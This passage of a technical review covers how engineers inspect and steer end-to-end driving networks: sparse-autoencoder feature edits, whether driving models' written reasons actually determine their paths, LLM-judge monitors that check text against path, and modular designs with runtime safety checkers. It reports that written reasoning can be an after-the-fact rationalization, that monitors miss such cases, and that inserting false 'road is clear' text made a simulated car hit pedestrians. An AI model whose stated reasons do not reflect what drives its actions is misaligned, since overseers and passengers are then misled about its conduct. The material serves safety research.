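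A feature's name can also be a poor guide to what it does. Feature 137, the best one for braking, belongs to the cluster for fast driving straight ahead, where braking is slightly below average. Someone who turned it up in order to drive faster would get more braking. (One possible reason is that a fast car has more speed to lose.)

Another experiment tested whether turning up features that respond to a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian causes braking. The direction matched in 61% of cases, not much better than chance, and the correlation was 0.172. Increasing the features that normally accompany sharper curves tended, if anything, to reduce curvature.

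The SAE was more clearly useful for choosing among the candidate paths. A small add-on network that used the SAE's features to correct the planner's scores reduced the ADE by 3.44%, compared with 2.74% for an add-on that used the original activations. The improvement in prediction is modest and doesn't depend on anyone understanding the features.

### Suppressing features linked to errors

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, tried to correct an existing policy. Their main example is GTRS, a planner that builds on Hydra-MDP and, like it, has a separate output head for each criterion. They inserted an SAE with 256 features just before these heads. Each candidate path has its own set of active features there, so they could examine why the planner scored one path higher than another.

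They first estimated each feature's influence with a method called attribution patching. For feature *i* and output head *h*, the estimate is

α = (∂f_h/∂zᵢ) × (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ),

where f_h is the head's score, zᵢ the feature's activity and z̄ᵢ its average activity. If the score rises by 0.2 for each unit of the feature, and the feature is 2 units above average, its estimated contribution is 0.4.

This is quick to compute but assumes the score changes linearly. For the most influential features, the researchers therefore used activation patching, which sets each feature to its average, reruns the heads and measures the actual change. They kept only the strongest links between features and heads.

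A feature's activity and its influence were quite different. In one scene, a feature associated with yellow road markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the straight path the planner chose. Features for "car ahead" affected every head, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect a learned correlation, since a car close ahead often coincides with an intersection or a red light. This would be another case of causal confusion.

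They then chose to suppress feature 177, which had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71, which were closely correlated with it. Setting all three to zero in every scene changed the NAVSIM results as follows.

| Score | With SAE | Three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
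| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall score rose by 0.096, but inserting the SAE had already lowered it from 0.524 to 0.496, so the gain over the original policy is 0.069. Even that gain is hard to attribute to the choice of features. Motzkus and Bernhard also tried SAEs of other sizes, and one with 1,024 features scored 0.552 with nothing suppressed, more than the original policy. They don't report the effect of suppressing three other features, or say whether they chose the three using data other than the NAVSIM test scenes. If they used the same scenes, the reported gain is probably too high.

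Progress fell, which suggests that the edit made the policy more cautious in general. Engineers could test whether the three features contained a specific error by comparing the edit with lowering the weight on progress, which requires no SAE.

### What feature editing needs before it counts as control

An edit should change the behavior engineers want to change and little else. Feature 326 comes fairly close on the six properties that Gagvani and colleagues measured, with 85% of its effect on sideways displacement. But they tested it where it was already most active, and an edit must also work, or at least do no harm, in other scenes. Suppressing feature 177 everywhere could remove a response needed in some rare situation. Tests of specificity should therefore include scenes unrelated to the fault, as well as edits of the same size to unrelated features. Zhang and colleagues made the second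 comparison by masking random cells.

The edit also has to keep working after updates. The number 137 wouldn't identify the same feature in a newly trained SAE, and a retrained policy may not have an equivalent feature. Gagvani and colleagues report one SAE for each block, all trained with the same random seed, so their results don't show how much the features depend on the seed. Researchers could retrain the policy and the SAE several times, look for the braking feature by the same procedure each time, and check whether turning it up has the same effect. Until someone does this, engineers would have to find and test their edits again after every software update.

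Neither SAE study let the edited policy drive. On a recorded scene, an edit that moves the planned path 0.3 meters to the left has no further effect, but in a moving car the policy soon plans again from its new position. It may then steer back and cancel the edit, or drift further left with each new plan. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which concerns robots, therefore holds that researchers must judge such edits by closed-loop behavior. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adjusts the strength of an edit while the robot moves. In one example, this kept a robot's arm higher while the robot still completed its task. A car would need a similar adjustment, since an edit strong enough to start it braking might otherwise keep it braking after the danger has passed.

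Closed-loop tests of small edits will need many drives, and a few impressive videos of an edited policy would prove very little. When Zhang and colleagues repeated identical drives in the HUGSIM simulator, the score of a single drive had a standard deviation of 12 points out of 100, because tiny differences in the first plan grew as the car moved. The average over 54 scenarios changed by only 0.4 points.

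## Whether a model's written reasons drive its path

Many driving VLAs generate a reason with each planned path, such as "slow down because the light is red". Researchers call this text a chain of thought. A person could read it to learn why the car drives as it does, or edit it to change the driving, but both uses assume that the path follows from the text.

### Two outputs from one scene

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a single sentence, while a VLA called AutoVLA writes several steps of reasoning and another, ORION, answers a series of questions about the scene. The network usually writes the text first and then plans the path. If *o* is the sensor input, *z* the text and *a* the path, the probability of a given text and path is

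π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o).

The last factor contains *o* as well as *z*, so the planner can use only the images and ego history and ignore the text. The text and the path will still tend to agree, because both come from the same scene. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, warns that the text may be an after-the-fact rationalization when a separate planner produces the path.

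Suppose a car approaches a red light while a pedestrian is on the crossing. The car outputs "yielding to the pedestrian" and brakes, but it would have braked for the light anyway. A passenger who trusted this explanation would wrongly expect the car to drive on if the pedestrian weren't there.

Three questions about a written reason are easy to confuse: whether the car drives better when the model writes one, whether the car does what the text describes, and whether changing the text changes the path to match. Suppose the model writes that it is braking for a pedestrian, and the car brakes. The text is consistent with the path, but the path may not depend on the text. To test for dependence, researchers could keep the images fixed, replace the text with "the way is clear" and see whether the car still brakes. Removing the pedestrian from the images would instead test whether the pedestrian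 affected the path.

### Whether writing a reason improves the driving

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded drives. Its average displacement error was 2.01 meters when it wrote its reason and 2.31 meters when they cut the text off after one token. Across clean images and eight kinds of noise, fog and lighting, the error was 11.8% lower when the model wrote its reason. But the model had learned to plan after a complete sentence, so the cut may have raised the error simply by giving the planner an unfamiliar input.

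In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training separate models with and without reasons. In closed-loop tests, the model with reasons scored 92.38 out of 100 and the model without them scored 92.60. A version with neither reasons nor camera images scored 92.54, while a version with both but without ego history, current speed and navigation data scored only 79.19. They also replaced the decision in the first model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, and the model still scored 92.17. The small drop suggests that the model planned mostly from other inputs, although an average score can hide changes in individual paths.

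The benefit of written reasoning may also depend on the model. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) finds that it helps weaker models but makes no difference to stronger ones or even harms them.

### Changing the text and the scene

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested dependence directly in four released models. They kept the images fixed and edited the model's own text in five ways:

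- deleting it
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length
- swapping in the decision from another scene
- having a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" around a truck on the right to "nudge right" around a truck on the left
- negating the decision with a template, so that a stop for a pedestrian becomes a statement that the path is clear

A network may react to any change of wording, so they also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning. The effect of an edit is

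d(edited) − d(paraphrased),

where *d* is the average distance from the path the model plans with its original text. For scale, they measured how far the path moves when the cameras go blank. The tests used 799 scenes from a dataset called DriveLM and 349 driving events from an NVIDIA dataset, with three random seeds. All values are in meters.

| Model and data | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Blank cameras |
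|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to a changed decision. Rewriting ORION's decision moved its path no more than a paraphrase did. ORION's text can affect its path, but not through its meaning. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *VLADriveBench* that one of ORION's own texts shortened the distance it planned to cover in three seconds by 0.44 meters on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 meters, and the word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.85 meters.

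Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its text had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it, but each of the three changes to the text's meaning moved the path by roughly half a meter or more. The largest effect was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between text and path is weak.

That comparison may understate the link between the written reasons and the path. Changing a sentence from a half-meter nudge left to a half-meter nudge right should move the end of the path by only about a meter, much less than blanking the cameras does. A fairer test would compare each shift with the change described in the new sentence. The distances also don't show whether the path moved in the right direction.

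Manalu and colleagues then edited out the object named in a model's reason. They marked it in every camera frame where it appeared and used an image editor to paint in the background, removing shadows and reflections too. After discarding edits that left visible traces, they had 157 removed objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then wrote a new reason and planned a new path.

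The new reasons never treated the removed object as still present, which is good evidence that they respond to the images. But the new path did not always match the new decision. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The researchers found such mismatches by inspecting the outputs and give examples, so it's unclear how common they are.

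### When agreement and dependence come apart

Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited outputs, counting how often the path ended on the side named in the text. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 NVIDIA scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

The Alpamayo figures are probably too low, because the test measured left and right from the car's initial heading. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a car whose written plan was to "nudge left" on a road bending right. Its path ended 6.58 meters to the right of its initial heading, but within the lane it moved from 0.96 meters right of center to 0.54 meters left, as planned.

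Even so, the models whose text agrees best with their paths are not the ones whose paths depend most on what the text means. Nguyen and colleagues found the same for speed. ORION's text and path usually agreed, even close to an obstacle. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell to 13% at medium distance from a stopped car, partly because its text still gave braking as the action when its own car had almost stopped. But only Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of replaced text. Text and path can agree because the model bases both on the same scene, and poor timing can lower agreement even when the path depends on the text.

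### Training the text and the path to agree

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. For 200 samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions wrote substantively different reasons and whether each version's reasons fit the scene. The researchers then checked which version had planned the more accurate path. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the written reasons stayed the same or got worse, so a more accurate path is not evidence of better reasons.

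Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic called Pinocchio to check five links:

- between the scene and its description
- between the description and the justification for a maneuver
- between the justification and the chosen maneuver
- between the maneuver and the path
- between the justification and the path

They trained their own planner with a reward that combined the critic's ratings with path accuracy. An output counted as faithful only if all five links passed. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 61.4% of their planner's outputs met this standard, compared with 57.5% for a planner whose reward compared its reasons with expert ones and 43.4% for a planner rewarded only for path accuracy. The reported gains of 4% and 18% are these differences in percentage points. Their planner's path error was 4.32 meters, compared with 4.17 for the planner trained only for accuracy.

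The gain over the stronger baseline came from the two links to the path. The description fit the scene in 69.2% of cases, compared with 76.9% for the baseline's. Google's Gemini model produced these scores and had also labelled the critic's training data, so the planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly. Gemini's judgments matched the majority view of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

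In a harder test, the researchers added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. Their planner produced a suitable reason and a matching path for 7.6% of the images, 1.6 times the rate for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five images against three, too few to establish a difference.

All of these scores measure consistency. Foutter and colleagues prove that, with a perfect judge, a path generated entirely through the text would pass every check. But they point out that a planner can also pass every check while computing its path without using the text.

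### Checking agreement while driving

Yu and colleagues designed a monitor that compares a model's text with its path during driving and raises an alarm when they disagree. They tested it on 150 pairs of texts and paths recorded from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated drives. People first judged whether each text was true to the scene, safe and coherent. A third of the texts failed, mostly because they described something that wasn't there or wasn't visible. Only three of the eight texts about yielding passed.

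Of the 100 remaining pairs, 26 were inconsistent and 9 had unsafe paths. The monitor uses an AI model as a judge to rate how well the path matches the text. One version gives the judge only the points of the path, and a "lane-aware" version adds the car's position relative to the lane. A simpler rule-based monitor matches phrases to movements.

| Monitor and judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | Median time |
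|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Path points, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 | Not reported |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 | Not reported |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |

The best version of the consistency monitor caught 81% of mismatches between text and path, with false alarms on 5% of consistent pairs. When used as a safety alarm, it flagged 78% of unsafe paths but also 20% of safe ones. Most of the flagged safe paths did differ from their text, but harmlessly. The two unsafe paths it missed matched their text, so even a perfect consistency monitor would have accepted them.

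These rates would probably be worse in a car, where nobody would remove the unreliable third of the texts first. Speed is another problem, since Alpamayo plans ten times a second. Of the judges timed, only Jev came close to that speed, and it raised false alarms on 30% of consistent pairs.

The car at the crossing would pass this check even if the red light alone caused the braking, because its text describes yielding and its path stops. The monitor never changes the text or the scene, so it can't distinguish a path that depends on the stated reason from one that merely matches it.

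### Editing reasons to control the car

Replacing a model's written reasoning is technically simple. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), a study of a robot policy, notes that anyone with access can read and replace the reasoning before the network produces its actions. But the policy writes new reasoning each time it plans, so a program must keep replacing it for the change to last.

In VLADriveBench, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether written reasons affect how Alpamayo 1.5 drives in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made the model travel 20.1 meters less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. Text telling it to accelerate had no clear effect on that drive. On another route, the model had got stuck in all four runs, but with the same kind of text it finished every time.

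The next test placed obstacles in the simulated road and repeatedly inserted text saying the road was clear. The car always stopped when Alpamayo used its own text. With the false text, the car hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped for a car blocking the lane. The text probably had more influence than it would on real roads because CARLA's images are unfamiliar to Alpamayo.

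Editing a model's written reasons is therefore not yet a usable way to control it. In AutoVLA and ORION, the meaning of the text has too little effect. In Alpamayo 1.5 it has a real effect, at least on speed, but a false sentence can override what the cameras show. None of these studies inserted two opposite, feasible decisions into the same scene and measured how often the model followed both, so it's unclear how reliably an edit produces the requested maneuver, even in Alpamayo 1.5.

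### Reading reasons to verify the driving

Reading the reasons is more useful, because a mismatch with the path or a sudden change in the text can be a warning sign. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that when noise, fog or poor lighting changed Alpamayo-R1's text, its path moved 5.3 times as far on average as when the text stayed the same. With mild noise, a change of text accompanied 79% of large path changes, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. With heavy noise, it accompanied 63%, with false alarms in 27%.

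They call this link correlational, since the text and the path may share internal features without one controlling the other. An alarm doesn't need a causal link to be useful, but this one compares each text with the text the model writes for a clean copy of the same images, and a car in fog has no clean copy. The text alone gives little warning, because the model described the lane ahead as clear just as confidently when the images were degraded.

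None of this verifies why a car acted. To find out why the car at the crossing braked, engineers would have to rerun the scene without the pedestrian, then with a green light, and then with both changes. The written reason can help them choose what to change first.

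## How control differs in modular, end-to-end and mixed systems

Engineers use probes, sparse autoencoders and written reasons to try to recover readable steps from a network trained end to end. A modular stack has such steps by design, and many current systems combine the two approaches. We can compare what people can inspect, change and test in each kind of system by following one request, "turn right but yield to the cyclist". The cyclist is riding beside the car and will go straight across the mouth of the side street.

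### One request in four designs

In a modular stack, navigation selects the side street, perception puts a box around the cyclist, and prediction forecasts where the box will be over the next few seconds. The planner then decides whether the car or the cyclist goes first. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) describes a textbook method for this, the s–t search. The search builds a grid of distance along the car's path against time, blocks every cell where the car would come too close to the cyclist's forecast position, and finds the path with the lowest penalty through the remaining cells.

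Suppose the cyclist will block the stretch from 12 to 16 meters ahead between two and four seconds from now. The car can go first by getting past 16 meters within two seconds, at an average of at least 8 meters per second. Or it can yield by staying short of 12 meters for four seconds, at an average of at most 3 meters per second. To enforce "yield", an engineer also blocks everything beyond 12 meters until the cyclist has passed. If the car cuts off the cyclist anyway, the engineer can tell from the logs whether the box was missing, the forecast was wrong or the planner chose to go first.

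In an end-to-end system, a single network receives images, ego history and the command "right". The usual command list has no entry for yielding to a cyclist. A policy that accepts language can take an instruction that includes yielding, but the swap tests give little reason to expect it to comply. If the car cuts off the cyclist, engineers have no bounding box or motion forecast to inspect.

UniAD is a compromise between these designs. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, built it from modules for tracking, mapping, forecasting, occupancy and planning, then trained them together. The modules exchange "queries", lists of numbers that each stand for a road user or a piece of the road. Engineers can decode these into boxes, lanes and forecast paths. The planner combines the car's own query with one of three learned vectors, which represent the commands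 left, right and forward. It has no vector for a command such as "yield".

The box around the cyclist is a side output, and erasing it from the display wouldn't change the plan. Hu and colleagues report that the planned path can stay reasonable even when the tracker misses an object. This is good for the driving, but it means the boxes don't show everything the plan depends on.

One step does depend on a readable output. After the network proposes a path τ̂, UniAD looks for the path τ that minimizes

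λ_coord ‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ_obs Σₜ D(τₜ, Ôₜ),

where Ôₜ is the map of occupied space at time *t*, and D is large close to occupied cells. The first part holds the path near the proposal and the second pushes it away from other road users. An engineer could raise λ_obs to give the cyclist more room. On nuScenes recordings, this step cut the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%, and the distance from the human driver's path grew slightly, from 1.76 to 1.81 meters.

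In the fourth design, the network passes its path to a run-time checker, which rejects it if the gap to the cyclist is too small.

| Design | What engineers can read | What they can change | What they can test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular stack | Boxes, forecasts, the planner's choice | The yielding rule | Each part |
| Single network | Inputs and path | Command or instruction, training data | Nothing smaller than the network |
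| UniAD | Also boxes, lanes, forecasts and occupancy | Also the collision term | Tracking, mapping and forecasts |
| Network with checker | Inputs, path and reason for a rejection | Also the checker's limits | The checker |

### The case for modules, premise by premise

The best-known formal argument for modules is in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016), by two founders of the modular tradition at Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers. The argument starts with a system that is allowed to fail with a probability of at most ε. To distinguish a failure rate of ε from one of 2ε, testers have to see failures, and even at 2ε they can expect only one in every 1/(2ε) examples. Validating the whole system therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, and training it probably takes far more.

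*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target of one fatality per billion hours, which would take about 30 billion miles of driving to demonstrate. Any change to the planning software would require driving those miles again.

Modules are supposed to avoid this by splitting a rare accident into several less rare events. Suppose the car hits the cyclist only if *T* things go wrong at once, for example if the camera and the radar both miss the cyclist. If z₁ to z_T are these events,

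P(accident) ≤ cᵀ × P(z₁) × … × P(z_T),

where *c* limits how much likelier each event becomes when the earlier ones have happened. With three events at one in a million each and *c* = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the formula in the 2016 paper, about 16 million examples without a failure would establish the three one-in-a-million rates with 95% confidence. No one could ever observe an event as rare as 10⁻¹⁸ directly.

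The multiplication is valid only if an accident requires several parts to fail together. That is true of two sensors detecting the same cyclist, but not of a chain of modules, where one failure can cause an accident. For example, the only planner may plan a turn in front of a cyclist whose bounding box is correct.

It also requires the failures to be nearly independent. If the camera and the radar each miss a cyclist once in 1,000 times, independent misses would coincide once in a million times. But if half of each sensor's misses happen in heavy rain, which falls 1% of the time, each sensor misses 5% of cyclists in the rain. Across all weather, both then miss the same cyclist about once in 40,000 times, 25 times as often as if the misses were independent. Measuring *c* directly doesn't save data either. If two parts each fail once in a million times, testers would need around a trillion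 examples to see them fail together even once, so a value like 1.1 has to come from engineering judgment.

Another premise is that dangerous objects are no harder to detect than others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reason that a car directly ahead is close and therefore easy to see, while rare vehicles mostly appear at the side of the road. This is plausible on a highway but less convincing for a cyclist at the car's rear corner, who may be partly outside a camera's view despite being very close.

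Finally, accidents must be very unlikely when every module works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a sudden tire explosion as an example of an accident that could still happen. But a cyclist may also swerve around a pothole after the forecasting module reasonably predicted that they would ride straight on. It's hard to decide whether the module has failed in such a case, and so hard to count its failures.

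The argument therefore supports independent backups better than it supports modules. Two separate end-to-end networks with different sensors and a rule to stop when they disagree could benefit from the same multiplication, while a modular stack with a single camera could not.

Learning theory doesn't favor supervised steps in every case, either. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies models that apply one learned step repeatedly. The number of training examples needed doesn't depend on the number of steps if the data show every step, and it grows at most in proportion to the number of steps if the data show only the final answer. But *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a problem in which learning the individual step takes many examples and learning the end result takes none. These results aren't about driving, but they suggest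 that the exponential gap in the 2016 paper comes from its premises about failures rather than from end-to-end training itself.

Mobileye's later statements are less mathematical. *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving* calls an end-to-end approach "neither necessary nor sufficient" for self-driving. *Driving AI* argues that a pure end-to-end approach brings the alignment problem to cars, meaning the difficulty of making a model's goals match what people want. *Autonomous Decisions* compares the choice of whether to build in hand-written rules to the bias-variance tradeoff in statistics. A hand-written yielding rule builds in assumptions that may be wrong (bias), while a network without one depends more on which drives happened to be in its training data (variance).

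### What gets lost between modules

The usual reply is that the interfaces themselves cause errors. Hu and colleagues argue that separately optimized modules lose information and accumulate errors. For example, a box holds a cyclist's position, size and speed. If the interface has no field for hand signals, the planner can't use the cyclist's turn signal, even if the camera captured it clearly. Separate objectives also make it harder to focus on the errors that matter most for driving. A detector's score may count a misplaced parked car 40 meters away as heavily as a misplaced cyclist next to the bumper.

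UniAD's collision rates are decent evidence for passing intermediate results to a jointly trained planner. The full design had an average collision rate of 0.430% on nuScenes recordings, compared with 0.773% for a version with no intermediate tasks and 0.941% for one that gave each task a separate output on shared features. These figures do not include a modular stack whose parts were trained separately. The dataset also limits this evidence, because Li and colleagues predicted the path well on nuScenes without any images.

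Wayve objects to hand-written rules more than to interfaces. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Vijay Badrinarayanan, the company's vice president of AI, as saying that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations that are hard to predict. He argues that human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious when they don't know what comes next. Nobody can write a rule for every situation, but a learned policy isn't automatically cautious in unfamiliar ones. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, planned paths straight into stationary obstacles that were easy to detect in its internal features. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop, but that he "wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other."

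### Replacing only the planner

Look tested the effect of a hand-built interface more directly. He kept UniAD's perception frozen and replaced its learned planner with 16 textbook planners. These planners received only UniAD's decoded outputs (objects, forecasts, occupancy and a mask of the drivable road), the command and the car's own motion. If the interface lost too much information, all 16 should have driven worse than the learned planner, which uses UniAD's richer internal features.

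Nine textbook planners drove better than UniAD's learned planner in the HUGSIM simulator. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100 over 436 scenarios. It hit a standing car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. In this case, discarding information did less harm than the learned planner did. These results don't show that hand-written planning is better in general, because seven textbook planners scored lower than UniAD's, and WA-JEPA, a newer learned model, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

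The experiment also shows how far readable outputs help in finding which module caused a crash. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception outputs, so UniAD's planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look can't tell whether perception or planning was responsible. Running the planners on the simulator's true object positions would help separate the two, but he leaves this for future work.

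Commands have a clear meaning in the textbook planners. When the command is "right", they consider only curves that turn right and choose the one that stays longest on the predicted road. Yet the best of these planners left the route in turns more often than UniAD's planner, because the road mask often lacked the side street.

Testing a module alone can also mislead. On nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark that supplies perfect object positions and a map, a simple planner that samples smooth paths around the route scored 90.0, while the planner that later did best in HUGSIM scored 81.6. In HUGSIM, with UniAD's imperfect perception, the simple planner scored 34.9 and the other scored 41.8. Scoring differences may explain part of this reversal, since nuPlan penalizes driving in the oncoming lane and HUGSIM doesn't. Forecasting modules have a similar problem. The supplement to *Planning-oriented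 Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that developers usually test them with hand-labelled boxes, which a moving car doesn't have.

Modular systems with learned parts are harder to check than their block diagrams suggest. Engineers can still locate a missing bounding box, but the detector is a network that they can't read line by line, and the next module's behavior depends on the kind of errors the detector makes. Even hand-written planners contain fitted numbers. Look tuned each planner's weights by random search on recorded scenes, and the weights it found for the s–t search barely let the car accelerate from a slow start.

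### How a run-time checker works

Some checkers calculate everywhere another road user could go. A cyclist riding at 5 meters per second, who can accelerate at 1 meter per second squared and brake at 5, will be between 2.5 and 12 meters farther along in two seconds. The checker accepts a path only if the car stays out of that stretch and can still stop safely afterwards. Otherwise the car uses the stopping maneuver from the last accepted path.

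Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses simpler rules for pairs of road users. It formalizes five principles: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give rather than something to take, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. For a car behind another vehicle, the minimum safe distance is

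d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the response time, *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time, b_min is the braking it guarantees afterwards, and b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the vehicle in front.

Suppose the cyclist is in front of the car before the turn, riding at 5 meters per second, while the car travels at 10. With ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 5 (all in meters per second squared), the safe distance is 5 + 0.25 + 15.125 − 2.5, or about 17.9 meters. If the gap falls below this, the car must make the "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

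The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. The gap is safe when the car sets off. Whenever it stops being safe, the car by definition has just enough room for the proper response, which ends with a safe gap or a stationary car. The proof fails if the cyclist brakes harder than b_max. A very high b_max protects against this, but then the car has to treat everyone ahead as if they were stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow a normal flow of traffic. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that in more general traffic, the proofs also need other road users to follow certain rules.

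*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how to apply these rules to a driving system that nobody can verify. The unverified system drives as long as the RSS condition holds. When the condition fails, a decision module gives control to a simple controller that carries out the proper response, then switches back once there is a comfortable margin. The unverified system can be any kind of network, because the proof concerns only the condition and the response.

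### When the checker's perception is wrong

The proof uses true distances, but the checker has to use measured ones. If it measures the cyclist's speed as 8 meters per second when the true speed is 5, it calculates a safe distance of 14.0 meters and accepts a gap of 15, which is almost three meters too short. If it misses the cyclist, it has no distance to check. If it detects a cyclist who isn't there, the car may brake hard in front of the traffic behind it.

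A checker that uses the network's perception tends to repeat its mistakes. UniAD's collision step relies on its own occupancy map, and UniAD still hit a car in 182 of the 436 HUGSIM runs. That step is a penalty rather than a veto, so a strict checker might have done better. The best textbook planner, which compares its path with the forecast for each vehicle, did no better than UniAD when other cars steered toward it, because the forecasts didn't include the swerve.

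Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, by having at least two independent subsystems detect every object. They calculate that with this design, around 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough for their target of one fatality per billion hours. Like the 2016 paper, the calculation assumes that the subsystems fail independently, an assumption that is weak in heavy rain.

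### Bounding behavior and directing it

A checker sets limits on driving without choosing a destination. As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains, a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake as it likes within its physical limits. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) likewise describes RSS as less about how to drive safely than about turning safety into conditions that people can check. This is how a checker that tests only safety would treat four responses to the request about the cyclist:

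| Network's proposal | Carries out the request | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right after the cyclist has passed | Yes | Accept |
| Turn right just in front of the cyclist | No | Reject |
| Turn right far ahead of the cyclist | No | Accept |
| Go straight on a clear road | No | Accept |

After rejecting the turn just in front of the cyclist, the fallback controller may stop the car until the cyclist has passed. The car would have stopped even without the request to "yield", though it appears to have obeyed it.

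Such a checker can't make a network respond to commands it ignores, because the checker's output depends only on the proposed path and the scene. If the network proposes the same path for "turn right" and "go straight", the checker returns the same result for both, and controllability stays at zero.

Engineers could add the route to the checker's conditions and reject any path that doesn't enter the side street. The checker would then have some influence over where the car goes, but only by choosing among the network's proposals, much as trajectory scoring does. If the network never proposes a right turn, the car waits at the junction indefinitely, unless the fallback planner can make the turn by itself. In that case, the fallback planner is a second driving system, and the passenger directs the car through that planner instead of the network.

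### What the companies say they run

Waymo gives the most specific account of a mixed system. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai describes replacing many specialized modules, which he calls "modular spaghetti", with fewer, larger models, but not a single one. A separate onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop", but also describes it as AI-based, with techniques such as reinforcement learning. Engineers can read and test a fixed limit on braking, but a learned judgment about traffic law needs separate validation. Waymo doesn't specify which checks are fixed and which are learned, or whether the layer has its own perception. Its cars have illegally passed stopped school buses, which such a layer should prevent, but the public record doesn't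 show why nothing stopped the cars.

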